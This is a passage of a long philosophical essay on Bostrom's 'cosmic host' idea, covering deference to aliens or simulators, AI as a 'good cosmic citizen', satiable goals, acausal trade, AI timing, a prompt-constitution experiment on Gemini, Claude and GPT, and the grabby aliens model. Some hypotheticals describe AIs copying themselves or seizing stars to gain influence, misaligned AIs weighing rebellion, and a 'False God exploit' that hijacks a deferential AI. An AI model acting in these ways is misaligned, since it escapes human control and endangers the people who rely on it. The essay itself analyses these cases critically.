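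| Humanity and distant aliens | None | None that we know of | Only the universe |
| Humanity and a simulator | None | Perhaps our existence | We live inside something the simulator runs |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) surveys philosophers' answers to the question of why anyone should obey the law of the country they live in. Some appeal to consent, including the tacit consent that people supposedly give by staying. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left. Humans are even less able to leave the cosmos than that man is to leave the ship. David Estlund has proposed that a refusal to consent has no force if refusing would be wrong, as it might be if an authority performs some morally necessary task. This could oblige us to obey a cosmic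 host without our agreement, but only if the host was performing such a task.

A better argument appeals to benefits we may have received. H. L. A. Hart's principle of fair play holds that people who restrict their own freedom in a joint enterprise can demand similar restraint from those who benefit from it. Suppose older civilizations agreed long ago to leave planets with primitive life alone, and that this is why nobody settled Earth before humans evolved. We would then owe our existence to their restraint. Robert Nozick objected to the principle that enjoying your neighbours' broadcasts doesn't oblige you to take a turn running their public entertainment system. Its defenders answer that entertainment is a minor good, while some goods are so important that we owe a fair share of the work of providing them even if we never asked for them. Being left alone to evolve would surely qualify.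 But the argument applies only if the civilizations actually held back under a shared rule, and we couldn't distinguish that from there being no civilizations nearby. The principle would also oblige us only to show similar restraint, not to defer to them on everything.

A third family of theories, based on proximity, holds that people who live side by side have a duty to accept common rules, because they will come into conflict without them. This reasoning applies only to civilizations whose ships could meet ours.

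Bostrom's cases are also much less persuasive if we change them to resemble our situation. Suppose the request to keep the window open comes by letter from people on another train, who dislike the thought of closed windows anywhere. You might humour them if the night is mild, but they have little claim on you. The householder's rules bind a guest because the house is hers. The cosmic host, despite its name, is defined only by its dominance, and need not own anything or have invited anyone. Humans have not immigrated, and are more like villagers who learn that a distant capital considers them its subjects. The immigrant comparison would fit better once probes from Earth began entering regions where others already lived.

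### Whether the host knows better

Someone who thinks that moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants or agrees to could still have an epistemic reason to defer:

1. There are such truths.
2. The host's members are far better than we are at finding truths in nearly every other field, and we have no reason to think ethics is an exception.
3. So their moral opinions are more likely to be correct than ours.
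4. So we should mostly defer to those opinions, as far as we can tell what they are.

This argument doesn't require contact, consent or a shared place, just as a patient can rely on a doctor she has never met. The second premise is the doubtful one. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) expected a superintelligence to surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", and the dispute is about how much of ethics is one.

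If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant mind may have no interest in doing right. It could still know what is right, just as psychopaths, on Bostrom's account, may predict moral reactions roughly as well as other people do while lacking the usual motives. The thesis is therefore compatible with the second premise, but it undermines our use of the conclusion, because cosmic norms are rules that the host supports, and a host may support a rule because it is convenient rather than because it is right.

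The size of this problem depends on how closely the norms follow the host's moral beliefs. Take yes-or-no moral questions, and suppose that we get 60% of them right and the host gets 90% right, with independent errors. When we disagree, the chance that the host is the one who is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6),

or about 86%. Now suppose the host's norms match its beliefs on half of the questions and otherwise reflect its interests, which agree with the moral truth half the time. The norms are then right 70% of the time, and if one conflicts with our judgment, the chance that the norm is right falls to 61%. If they match its beliefs on only a quarter of the questions, they are right 60% of the time and are no better a guide than our own judgment.

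A highly intelligent mind might also lack moral insight for a deeper reason. Perhaps nobody can fully understand what is bad about agony without being able to feel it. If so, a mind that cannot suffer might know every other fact about pain and still not fully understand why it is bad. This view is contested, but anyone who takes it seriously should want to know whether the host's members can suffer before deferring to them on suffering.

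### An abhorrent host

Suppose the host's members allow one another to torture simulated people for entertainment. The prudential argument is unaffected, since going along with such a host may still be in our interest. But the constitutive argument seems to imply that the torture is permissible, at least by the standards of higher morality.

Bostrom accepts that a society's norms could fail to give weight to suffering. He expects pressure for reform in human societies, because the people who make the norms suffer under bad ones. The host's victims would have no such influence over its norms. He also discusses people who have adopted the norm "might makes right". He suggests that our word "wrong" may be permanently tied to our own norms. If so, these people could be saying something true in their language when they call it permissible to treat the powerless however one likes, without its being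 permissible in our sense. We would then not have to call the host's torture permissible. But if the host's norms can't change what is right in our sense when they are cruel, it is hard to see how they could when they are kind.

The derivative ground fails more clearly. Bostrom's cases involve stuffy or draughty compartments, odd house rules and mildly harmful laws, but a guest who hears the householder beating a child has no duty to respect the custom of the house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists who think we have a natural duty to obey just laws hold that a legal order that gives some of its subjects no rights against torture lacks legitimate authority, even if it is democratic.

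On the epistemic ground, the host's view still counts as evidence. If you are 99.9% sure that torture for entertainment is wrong, and you learn that a judge who is right 90% of the time thinks it acceptable, you should still be about 99.1% sure. On a question where you had no idea, the same judge's opinion should move you from 50% to 90%. So even a very reliable host would have most to teach us where we are unsure, and little where we are close to certain.

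A host that gained its position by conquest is a harder case. Thomas Hobbes thought conquerors gain authority over those they allow to go about their business, because the conquered consent by submitting. John Locke denied that submission is consent, and few philosophers today think agreeing under threat of violence creates a moral duty. Yet many states began in conquest, and their citizens may still have good reason to obey laws that are now just. Conquest does the most damage to the constitutive ground. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect the preferences of the host's members weighted by their power. If they do, and a faction that forbids torture loses a war to one that permits it, the norm would change, and part of morality would change with it.

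### What separates authority from power

This difficulty goes back to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which a man tells Socrates that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If the host supports a norm because the norm is right, then something other than the host's support makes it right, and the host is at most a good judge of what is right. If the norm is right because the host supports it, then the host could have made torture right, and calling its norms good would mean only that they are the host's.

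A defender of the constitutive ground might answer that cosmic norms are highly idealized, since Bostrom expects superintelligent minds to have followed their reasoning much further than we can. But correcting a cruel person's factual mistakes doesn't make him kind if his cruelty doesn't depend on them. We could stipulate that the idealized members also care about their victims, but then their norms would be worth following because of that care.

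Political philosophers draw a similar line between a government that people generally obey and one that has a right to be obeyed. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify submitting to someone else's will. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out, an authority has to serve its subjects. The normal way to establish that someone has authority over you is to show that you would follow the reasons that already apply to you better by accepting their directives than by judging each case yourself. The directives should also be based on reasons you already have, such as your reason to pay a fair share towards public goods. When these conditions hold, a directive replaces your own weighing of the case. They do not hold where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well, as in choosing your friends.

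A host could have unlimited power and still fail this test. If a simulator banned large computers only to save itself money, the rule would not be based on any reason we have. Other norms could pass. Raz thinks authorities often earn their legitimacy by coordinating people, and expanding civilizations might badly need someone to decide who goes where. On this account, a host might also have authority over some matters, such as borders in space, but not over how humans should live.

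Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, discusses a further condition: the subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. She doubts that people can always do so even with a familiar body, and her example is the board of a yacht club. The club's members can at least look at how well the board has run the marina. We have no record of how the host's norms have worked out for anyone. On David Enoch's account, someone who exercises authority must also intend to give you a reason and communicate that intention, so a silent host wouldn't even be trying to exercise authority over us. (Customs can bind people without anyone having issued them, and cosmic norms may be more like customs than commands. But we usually respect a custom because others rely on it, which brings back the question of how we are related to them.)

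Raz's test may be too generous. Thomas Christiano describes a man, George, who opposes the Nazis and agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he knows he will do it badly. Following their orders serves his aims better than anything else he could do, so the Nazis seem to meet Raz's main condition, but it would be perverse to conclude that they have authority over him. Christiano thinks authority requires a minimally just system of cooperation between ruler and subject. On that view, a host would have to treat us with some justice before its norms could bind us.

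This makes one of Bostrom's claims hard to accept. He lists ways influence over cosmic norms might be shared, including one vote per person, one vote per unit of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. He says we should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order has another. This advice is reasonable if the order is legitimate. But a rule that gives the strong more votes isn't legitimate just because the order has adopted it, and we would have to use our own sense of fairness to judge whether the order was legitimate.

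### Simulators, distant aliens and God

A simulator could enforce its wishes anywhere in our world, which gives us a direct prudential reason to respect them. Aliens beyond our reach could affect our interests only through the sort of cooperation at a distance that evidential decision theory supports. The moral grounds also differ. If we owe a simulator anything, it may be gratitude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that some philosophers also offer gratitude as a reason to obey the state. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he owes his birth and education to the laws of Athens. But grown children can be grateful to their parents without obeying them, and people whose simulated lives contain plagues and famines may have less reason to be grateful.

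Distant aliens did nothing to create us, and what we would owe them resembles what equals owe each other. But their moral views would be better evidence of what is right than a simulator's. If thousands of civilizations with separate histories reached the same moral view, their agreement would be evidence for it, unless they agreed only because similar circumstances gave them similar biases. A lone simulator offers only one opinion, and knowing how to run simulations may not bring any special wisdom.

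We also can't infer from a simulator's power that it wants deference, and obeying it might defeat its purpose. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could guarantee it with a legal injection, but they hold back because they want the child to choose freely. Likewise, a historian who simulates young civilizations to see how they decide about AI would learn less if the people in them were trying to please her.

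Lincoln Cannon, the religious transhumanist who wrote *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, thinks the host functions as God, whatever we call it, and he reads cosmic norms as divine law. He draws on the teaching of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, that the Gods made laws so that less intelligent beings could learn to become like them, and that God works without compulsion. Such laws would do well on Raz's test because they would exist to benefit those who follow them.

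Cannon expects the host to be so benevolent because, he thinks, intelligences tend to cooperate when their powers are roughly equal, and at the limit cooperation looks just like compassion. This may be true among the host's members, but humans are far less powerful than they are. He also contrasts Christ, who would raise others up, with Satan, who would raise himself above them. Anyone choosing between two such beings needs a moral standard that doesn't come from their power, so the theological reading doesn't answer Socrates's question.

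### If humanity is early

The reasons so far depend on norms already being in place. But humanity might be one of the first civilizations to get this far, in which case there may not yet be a community of civilizations that has agreed on any norms.

This reply depends on where the host is assumed to be. It doesn't apply to simulators, who would already have to exist to run our world. In an infinite universe, humanity could also be the first civilization in its region while countless older ones exist beyond its reach. The reply works best against the derivative ground, since we can't be guests of civilizations that don't exist, and against any claim that neighbours already expect something of us.

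An early civilization might still have a prudential reason for restraint, because later civilizations could judge it by rules they work out among themselves. On the constitutive ground, what is right for us would depend on norms that form later. This becomes strange if we are powerful enough to shape those norms, because we could then make our own conduct right by ensuring that they permit it, a justification few people would accept from anyone else.

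If we are early, humility would also mean avoiding making too many decisions for those who come later, rather than deferring to decisions others have made. Suppose the first passenger to board a train welds the compartment window shut. Nobody else is there to object, but everyone who boards later will have to sleep without fresh air.

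## What a good cosmic citizen would require of AI design and timing

Even if cosmic norms exist and we have some reason to follow them, humans will get few chances to do so in person, because a superintelligence would run any expansion into space. Bostrom therefore argues that we should design any superintelligence to become a good cosmic citizen, one that respects cosmic norms and cooperates with other members of the cosmic host.

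Bostrom models the good cosmic citizen on a well-brought-up adult. Parents usually have both moral and selfish reasons to raise children who follow their community's norms, and a good citizen contributes to the community without insisting on getting their own way. Good citizens also have lives of their own, and Bostrom expects that the norms might let a cosmic citizen use some of its resources for its own purposes, however odd, and have some say in what the norms should be. If other members of the host were fighting, it might help as neutral countries sometimes do, with humanitarian aid or proposals for a settlement. He adds that clumsy meddling can do harm and draw the meddler into the war.

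An AI aligned with human wishes does what humans want, and an AI that merely obeys the strongest party does what the most powerful party around wants. The three kinds of AI come apart in cases like these:

| Situation | Aligned with human wishes | Obeys the strongest party | Good cosmic citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans want a galaxy that the norms reserve for a later arrival | Takes it | Takes it, unless someone stronger than humans objects | Leaves it |
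| A powerful neighbour demands help in robbing a third civilization, against the norms | Helps only if humans want to | Helps | Refuses |
| Humans want to turn Mars into a garden, and the norms allow it | Does it | Does it, unless someone stronger than humans objects | May do it, if it has human goals |

The Mars case shows that a good citizen can have a wide range of goals. An AI could serve humans within limits set by cosmic norms, much as a lawyer serves a client within the law. If humans wanted their AI to respect those norms, aligning it with their wishes would make it a good citizen. Citizenship is harder to distinguish from obedience. If the norms give members influence in proportion to their power, following them will usually mean doing what the strongest want, and the two will differ only when the strongest break the norms.

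Bostrom also considers a superintelligence fully aligned to the host. In the limiting case, it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. He mentions this as a reason for the host to welcome such an AI, since it limits how badly things could go. But it is a serious drawback for humans, because the lives of people who relied on the AI for food and medicine would depend on its guess about the wishes of parties it had never met.

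### How to weight the votes

How hard a good citizen may push for its own goals depends on how the cosmic order distributes influence. Besides votes by person, free energy or power, Bostrom mentions one vote per country, one per civilization, and one per "int8 operation", a basic step of arithmetic on AI chips. Earlier civilizations, or those with certain kinds of preferences, might also get extra votes.

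The division of votes depends heavily on what we count. Suppose one civilization has nine billion people around one star, and another is a single mind drawing on 999 similar stars. The first has nearly all the votes if we count persons, half if we count civilizations, and 0.1% if we count energy.

An AI could also inflate most of these quantities. It could copy itself if each person gets a vote, split its colonies into separate civilizations if each civilization gets one, or seize stars if votes depend on energy. Seniority is harder to fake, but rewarding it encourages everyone to race to be first. Designers don't know which scheme applies, if any does, so they can hardly build in the right weights. They could instead aim to build an AI that doesn't try to maximize its share of the votes and would accept a small one.

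### Goals that a small share can satisfy

An AI's goals determine whether it can be satisfied with a small share of the available resources. Goals are resource-satiable if a small share can nearly fulfil them. Bostrom thinks human values are largely like this, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent, since the expected number of galaxies is one in both cases.

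As an illustration, suppose that *g* galaxies fulfil a goal to the degree

*g* / (*g* + 0.1),

which approaches 1 as *g* grows. One galaxy fulfils the goal to 0.91 and a hundred to 0.999. The sure galaxy is then worth 0.91 and the gamble only 0.01.

Preferring the sure galaxy in Bostrom's example is a sign of diminishing returns, though. Satiability is a stronger property, and the example doesn't quite establish that human values have it. Someone whose satisfaction grew with the square root of the number of galaxies would also choose the sure one, since its expected satisfaction is 1 and the gamble's is 0.1. But a hundred galaxies would satisfy this person ten times as much as one, and no number would be enough. Some human values lack even diminishing returns. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that hedonistic utilitarianism gives an extra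 happy mind the same value whether ten or ten billion others already exist.

An AI with satiable goals will settle for less to avoid a war. Suppose two AIs claim the same 100 galaxies, each has an even chance of winning a war, and one offers the other ten galaxies to go away. A paperclip maximizer expects 50 galaxies on average from fighting, so it refuses unless the war would be very destructive. An AI with the satiable goal above gets a utility of 0.99 from the ten galaxies and an expected utility of 0.50 from fighting, so it accepts.

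Satiable goals alone do not stop an AI from taking resources it barely needs. If ten galaxies almost fully satisfy its goal, an eleventh would still satisfy it slightly better, and the AI will take it if doing so requires almost no resources and nobody objects. Satiable goals therefore benefit neighbours who can bargain with the AI. Civilizations that have not yet arisen can't offer it anything, so they would have to rely on its respect for norms.

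Researchers are already working on a more down-to-earth version of the idea. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing returns, so that they would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned AI with this attitude would prefer modest pay to a rebellion that might fail, and Thornley and MacAskill think that payments on the order of ten cents a day could be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty that developers can feasibly train AIs only on low-stakes gambles. If caution learned on gambles over a few dollars does not carry over to gambles over billions, we should not expect it to carry over to gambles over galaxies.

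### Why cooperativeness might matter more than goals

Bostrom suggests that a host would plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about which goals it has. If a host had a thousand members who all wanted different things, a greedy newcomer that shared one member's goal would please that member but compete with the other 999. A newcomer with a goal nobody shared would have something to offer every member if it were content with 1% of its territory and willing to trade the rest. An AI's cooperativeness would depend partly on whether limited resources can satisfy it and partly on whether its decision theory lets it cooperate with civilizations it can never reach.

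Bostrom finds the argument that the host has no reason to care how we build our AI very shaky. This argument depends on two assumptions: that the host's members are all superintelligences built by civilizations like ours, and that every goal we might choose is already common among them. Our AI's goals would then come from the same distribution as theirs, which seems fair to everybody. But the host may have members with quite different origins, and its norms may not simply reflect how many members want what. And if each member wants high reward for itself, they would all prefer a newcomer that wanted high reward for them rather than for itself.

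The alignment problem is how to give an AI the goals that humans intend. Whether a host would want humans to solve it depends on what happens when alignment fails. If failures tend to produce AIs with resource-hungry goals that compete with one another, the host would probably prefer humans to succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. But if nearly all failures, on every planet, produce AIs with the same resource-hungry goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may well prefer humans to fail, because the new AI would be an ally.

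That second possibility should trouble anyone who wants to treat the host's wishes as a moral guide, since the host would be hoping for humans to lose control of their future. The host's interests and ours could also diverge in a less dramatic way. Bostrom notes that it may be technically easier to give an AI a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. An AI whose only goal was to maintain one chess museum could get along well with every other civilization and still not care whether anyone on Earth survived. Unless cosmic norms protect a superintelligence's makers, humans need it to be aligned with them as well as a good cosmic citizen.

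### Value porosity

The 2014 paper describes a fallback that might serve both aims if we can't specify human values in time. In this "Hail Mary" approach, named after the long, desperate pass in American football, we would give our AI the goal of pleasing alien AIs, hoping that some of them care about beings like us.

Bostrom proposes to do this with a porous value, one that concerns a vast region but takes up hardly any of its resources. For example, our AI might want alien superintelligences everywhere to build a "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte data file. Our AI can't build cookies in places it will never reach, so it has a reason to let the aliens influence what it does here in return for building cookies there. The deal would be a form of acausal trade, made without exchanging messages.

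Let *U*₁ measure how well the AI achieves its main goal, and *U*₂ the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. When *U*₁ is positive, the AI maximizes

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂),

where *γ* sets how much it cares about cookies. (The full formula adds a tiny term to keep the AI interested in cookies when *U*₁ is zero, and has a second version for negative *U*₁.)

Suppose that our attempt to specify human values fails, and we get an AI that wants paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies. With *γ* at 0.1, persuading 1% of alien AIs to build cookies multiplies *U* by 1.001, so the AI would give up as much as 0.1% of its galaxies for it, or about 100 million. Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains from this trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the say within that group. Humans would still get 100 galaxies.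 (The paper gives a billion and a thousand for these two results, but its own formula yields the lower figures.)

The cookie is hard to design. We have to be able to program it and a superintelligence has to be able to guess it, but a civilization at our level should not be able to find it, and nobody should make it by accident. Bostrom considers using the human genome, so that only AIs from human-like species would know what to build. But in a sparsely populated universe, probably nobody else would have our DNA. If the universe were crowded enough for someone to have it, so many species would have set up similar schemes that almost any plausible genome would match what some AI wanted. Alien AIs could then build one at random and find a trading partner, whatever their own origins.

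Counting the cookies raises further problems. If *U*₂ were the fraction of regions the size of our observable universe that contain a cookie, and only one such region in 10²⁰⁰ had a superintelligence, no trade could noticeably change *U*. If *U*₂ were the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie, aliens could gain influence by copying themselves. Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently. The scheme is meant to encourage cooperation, but this rule would still give an AI some incentive to stop others from arising, at least where it can reach far enough to do so.

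### Preventing conflict between AIs

We have reasons to want cooperative AIs even if there is no cosmic host. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk released in 2019, is about keeping powerful AIs from fighting, coercing and extorting one another. The center worries mainly about suffering on a cosmic scale, and it thinks threats by AIs against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of it.

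The agenda draws on economic models of war. Suppose two powers dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one has a 60% chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 for the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 for the weaker one. If they trust the same war simulator, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. This has an expected value of 60 for the stronger side and 40 for the weaker one, which is 10 more than war for each.

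Rational parties might fight anyway, mainly because they may have private information about their strength and an incentive to bluff, or because they may be unable to commit to the result. The loser of the simulated war could still attack, and a power that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight before it does.

AIs might be much better than humans at making credible commitments, for instance by letting others inspect their code. This would help them keep treaties, but it would also make their threats more believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each has a reason to be the first to throw out their steering wheel where the other can see, but if both do it, they crash. Close monitoring might catch a rival preparing such a commitment, but it also lets each side see the other's commitments, which is what makes them useful. Clifton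 therefore leaves open when transparency makes these races to commit better or worse.

The agenda also covers surrogate goals. An AI could commit to responding to threats as if it cared about something harmless, such as keeping a certain glass sphere intact. An extorter would then threaten the sphere instead of people, and carrying out the threat would break only the sphere. The AI has to give in to these threats as readily as it would have given in to threats against people, or extorters will go back to threatening people.

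The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that making powerful AIs more cooperative is valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future, whatever their aims. This seems largely right, and it makes cooperativeness the easiest part of good cosmic citizenship to defend to someone who doubts that cosmic norms exist. But an AI has to defend itself if others exploit it, so its cooperation should depend on how they behave.

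### Whether a host would want us to hurry

If no member of the host can reach our region, cosmic norms can have little effect here today, because humans barely know or care about them. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and far more able to act on them. Bostrom infers that the host may want us to build one, provided the host expects our region to go better with it. He then considers three possible effects of delay to decide whether the host would want this to happen soon.

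Delaying superintelligence by a century is negligible on an astronomical scale, but even decades could matter if the host cares about individuals on Earth. About 60 million people die each year. Bostrom estimates that people alive now make up 5% of all humans so far, so a year's deaths amount to about 0.04% of everyone who has ever lived. If present AI systems or their successors count as minds, the number of digital minds may be doubling every year. At that rate, each new year contains as much digital life as all previous years together. Delay could also change how much computing a simulator needs. If the simulation ends on a fixed date, a later superintelligence reduces the computing required, but if it ends when superintelligence arrives, delay increases it. Bostrom tentatively treats all of this as comparatively unimportant to the host.

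Bostrom thinks most delays would make it less likely that superintelligence is ever built, though a delay could in principle make it more likely by avoiding a race that would lead to a civilization-destroying war. During a delay, humans might go extinct, perhaps through new weapons, or a regime might use AI to suppress dissent so effectively that society stagnated for good. He considers the yearly risk of extinction quite low at present but is less sure about permanent stagnation, because the event that causes it may happen long before anyone notices that progress has stopped.

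The kind of delay matters too. In one of his examples, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops for six months to check its safety measures. That pause ends by the time competitors catch up, if not sooner. In another, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI models for six months. The ban might last longer than planned as opinion hardens and the agencies that enforce it grow.

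**The character of the superintelligence.** With more time, researchers are more likely to solve alignment, and people may come to appreciate the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. But if superintelligence comes early, there may be less spare computing power for it to exploit, so its first stages may be less explosive and easier to manage. It is also unclear whether an aligned AI would suit the host better than an unaligned one. Bostrom thinks the effect of timing on the AI's character is potentially important but cannot say whether it favors earlier or later development.

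His conclusion therefore rests on the chance that superintelligence is never built, the only effect he considers both important and at least moderately clear. Other things equal, he thinks the host would disfavour delays that significantly increase that chance. This is a much weaker claim than saying the host wants us to hurry, and he accepts that the host may want us to solve alignment first if we can do so without much risk of never building superintelligence.

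"Other things equal" is also a large qualification. Let *P* be the probability that superintelligence is eventually built, and *q* the probability that it is then a good citizen. Suppose a good citizen is worth 1 to the host, a quarrelsome AI –1, and no superintelligence 0. The host's expected value is

*P*(2*q* – 1).

Say *P* is 95%, *q* is 60%, and a delay would lower *P* to 90%. The delay is worthwhile for the host if it raises *q* by just 0.6 percentage points. If *q* starts at 90%, it has to rise by 2.2 points. So even a slight effect on character can outweigh a considerable risk of never building superintelligence. If *q* is below 50%, the host would rather we never built it, so that risk counts in favour of delay. We may be unsure how delay in general affects an AI's character, but the effect of a particular delay, such as six months of testing a finished system, could be much more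 predictable.

### Timing for people alive now

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but considered only the interests of people who already exist. He set aside aliens, simulations, trade between superintelligences and unusual decision theories.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

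(1 – *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%. The calculation also ignores how the years are distributed. By the same arithmetic, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would slightly raise average life expectancy.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while the AI becomes safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

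(*m*₀ – *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is still 19%. If it halves every year, the best wait is about four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best for people, because too many would die before waiting reduced the risk much.

Later versions of the model add discounting, quality of life, aversion to risk and safety tests. In these versions, the best course is often to reach the threshold of superintelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers could learn most by studying the actual system. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, though he notes that any lead today is a matter of months. A government moratorium could push the work into the military,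 and he thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the option most likely to become permanent. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Both papers favour short pauses that end by themselves, but for different reasons. In the 2026 models, the urgency comes from the 170,000 people who die every day, a loss that the cosmic host paper treats as comparatively unimportant. If doctors learned to stop ageing without superintelligence, the best wait for existing people could become much longer, but the host would have the same reason to worry that we might never build superintelligence. Conversely, the 2026 calculation would not change if an AI took a million galaxies from other civilizations. We therefore can't use the 97% figure to infer what risks a host would want us to take.

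### Cosmic constitutions in models' prompts

The *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* project tested whether written instructions can steer existing AI models towards cosmic norms. The experimenters started with a 37-clause constitution, a statement of the values an AI should follow, modelled on one that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Six AI-generated "delegates", including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one representing the cosmic host, proposed amendments to each clause. AI models then merged the amendments into two versions of the constitution, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance. A third constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only decision theory, chiefly the idea of choosing the policy one would want all similar agents to follow.

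In results from March 2026, models responded to 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with one of these constitutions or none in their prompts. In each scenario, they chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following the host's norms. Most models completed the set three times.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18% of the time without a constitution. The 90% version of the constitution raised this by 17 percentage points, the 10% version lowered it by 15, and the version with only decision theory raised it by 25. Under the 90% version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved away from the cosmic option.

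With 30 scenarios, one changed answer shifts the score by 3.3 points, so Gemini's 17 points correspond to about five scenarios and Claude's 3 points to one. Repeating each scenario three times reduces random variation, but it doesn't make up for having so few scenarios.

The effect of the decision-theory constitution is the most interesting result because it suggests that Gemini was not just reacting to mentions of aliens. But that constitution also left out a rule, present in the 90% version, that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. Several models cited this priority when they abandoned the cosmic option in a scenario with trillions of suffering simulated minds. Gemini may have moved further because the rule was missing. A control with a scrambled constitution of the same length would help separate reasoning from imitation, but the experimenters didn't run one. In two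 panel discussions under the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro also insisted that the text expressed far more confidence in the host than it did, even as the other models quoted the correct wording.

AI models wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions, so the tests partly measure how models respond to other models' fiction. Text in a prompt may also have much less effect than training. Nobody knows what cosmic norms require, so a high score shows that a model follows a text about the host, not that it would make a good cosmic citizen. Deference to the host could even be dangerous. In one debate, the models raised the possibility of a "False God exploit", in which someone takes control of a deferential AI by posing as the host.

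Newer models have superseded all of those tested. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 12 points under the 90% version and 26 under decision theory alone. As of May 2026, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* listed no runs on later generations, but it did list follow-up work on the older ones. That work included strategic games to check whether the constitutions change models' actions as well as their answers, and attempts to find and alter the preference for one decision theory over another in the open model Qwen3-32B.

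## The grabby civilizations model: how many others there are and how far away

How much is at stake for other civilizations depends first on whether any are within reach. Telescopes have found none, but in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate their number from how early humans appeared, how long certain stages of life's history took on Earth, and how empty the sky looks. Their model covers only grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

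### Why humans look early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest, red dwarfs, can last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If planets around those stars can support life, nearly all the habitable time in the universe is still to come, so it is odd that we appeared this early.

It is much odder if evolution had to pass through "hard steps", an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A step is hard if it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one such step, and the origin of complex cells another. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance of completing it within a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a row, the chance is about

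*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × … × *a*ₙ).

If two steps take 50 billion and 500 billion years on average, a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has about a 0.05% chance of completing both. That chance roughly quadruples if the planet stays habitable twice as long. With six sufficiently hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is about a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

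Biologists use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in a single cell. Any given cell is very unlikely to acquire them all, but a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. Likewise, a civilization could be very unlikely to arise on any one planet and still arise somewhere.

Hanson and colleagues combined this power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilizations should appear as early as we did, for nearly any number of hard steps. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be among the earliest 11% if there were six hard steps.

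They explain our apparent earliness with a deadline. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe within the next several billion years, nobody can arise in empty space after that, so the late civilizations that made us look early never appear. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats each civilization's birth as independent of the others. The future takeover changes which civilizations we are comparing ourselves with, but it doesn't cause us to be early. This explanation works whatever kind of planet or biology the late civilizations would have had.

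### The three parameters

To simulate the model, the researchers scatter possible starting points at random through space and give them start dates that follow the power law. They delete every point that falls in space an earlier civilization has already reached. The rest expand at the same speed until they meet. The model's three unknowns are the power in the power law, the overall rate at which grabby civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand.

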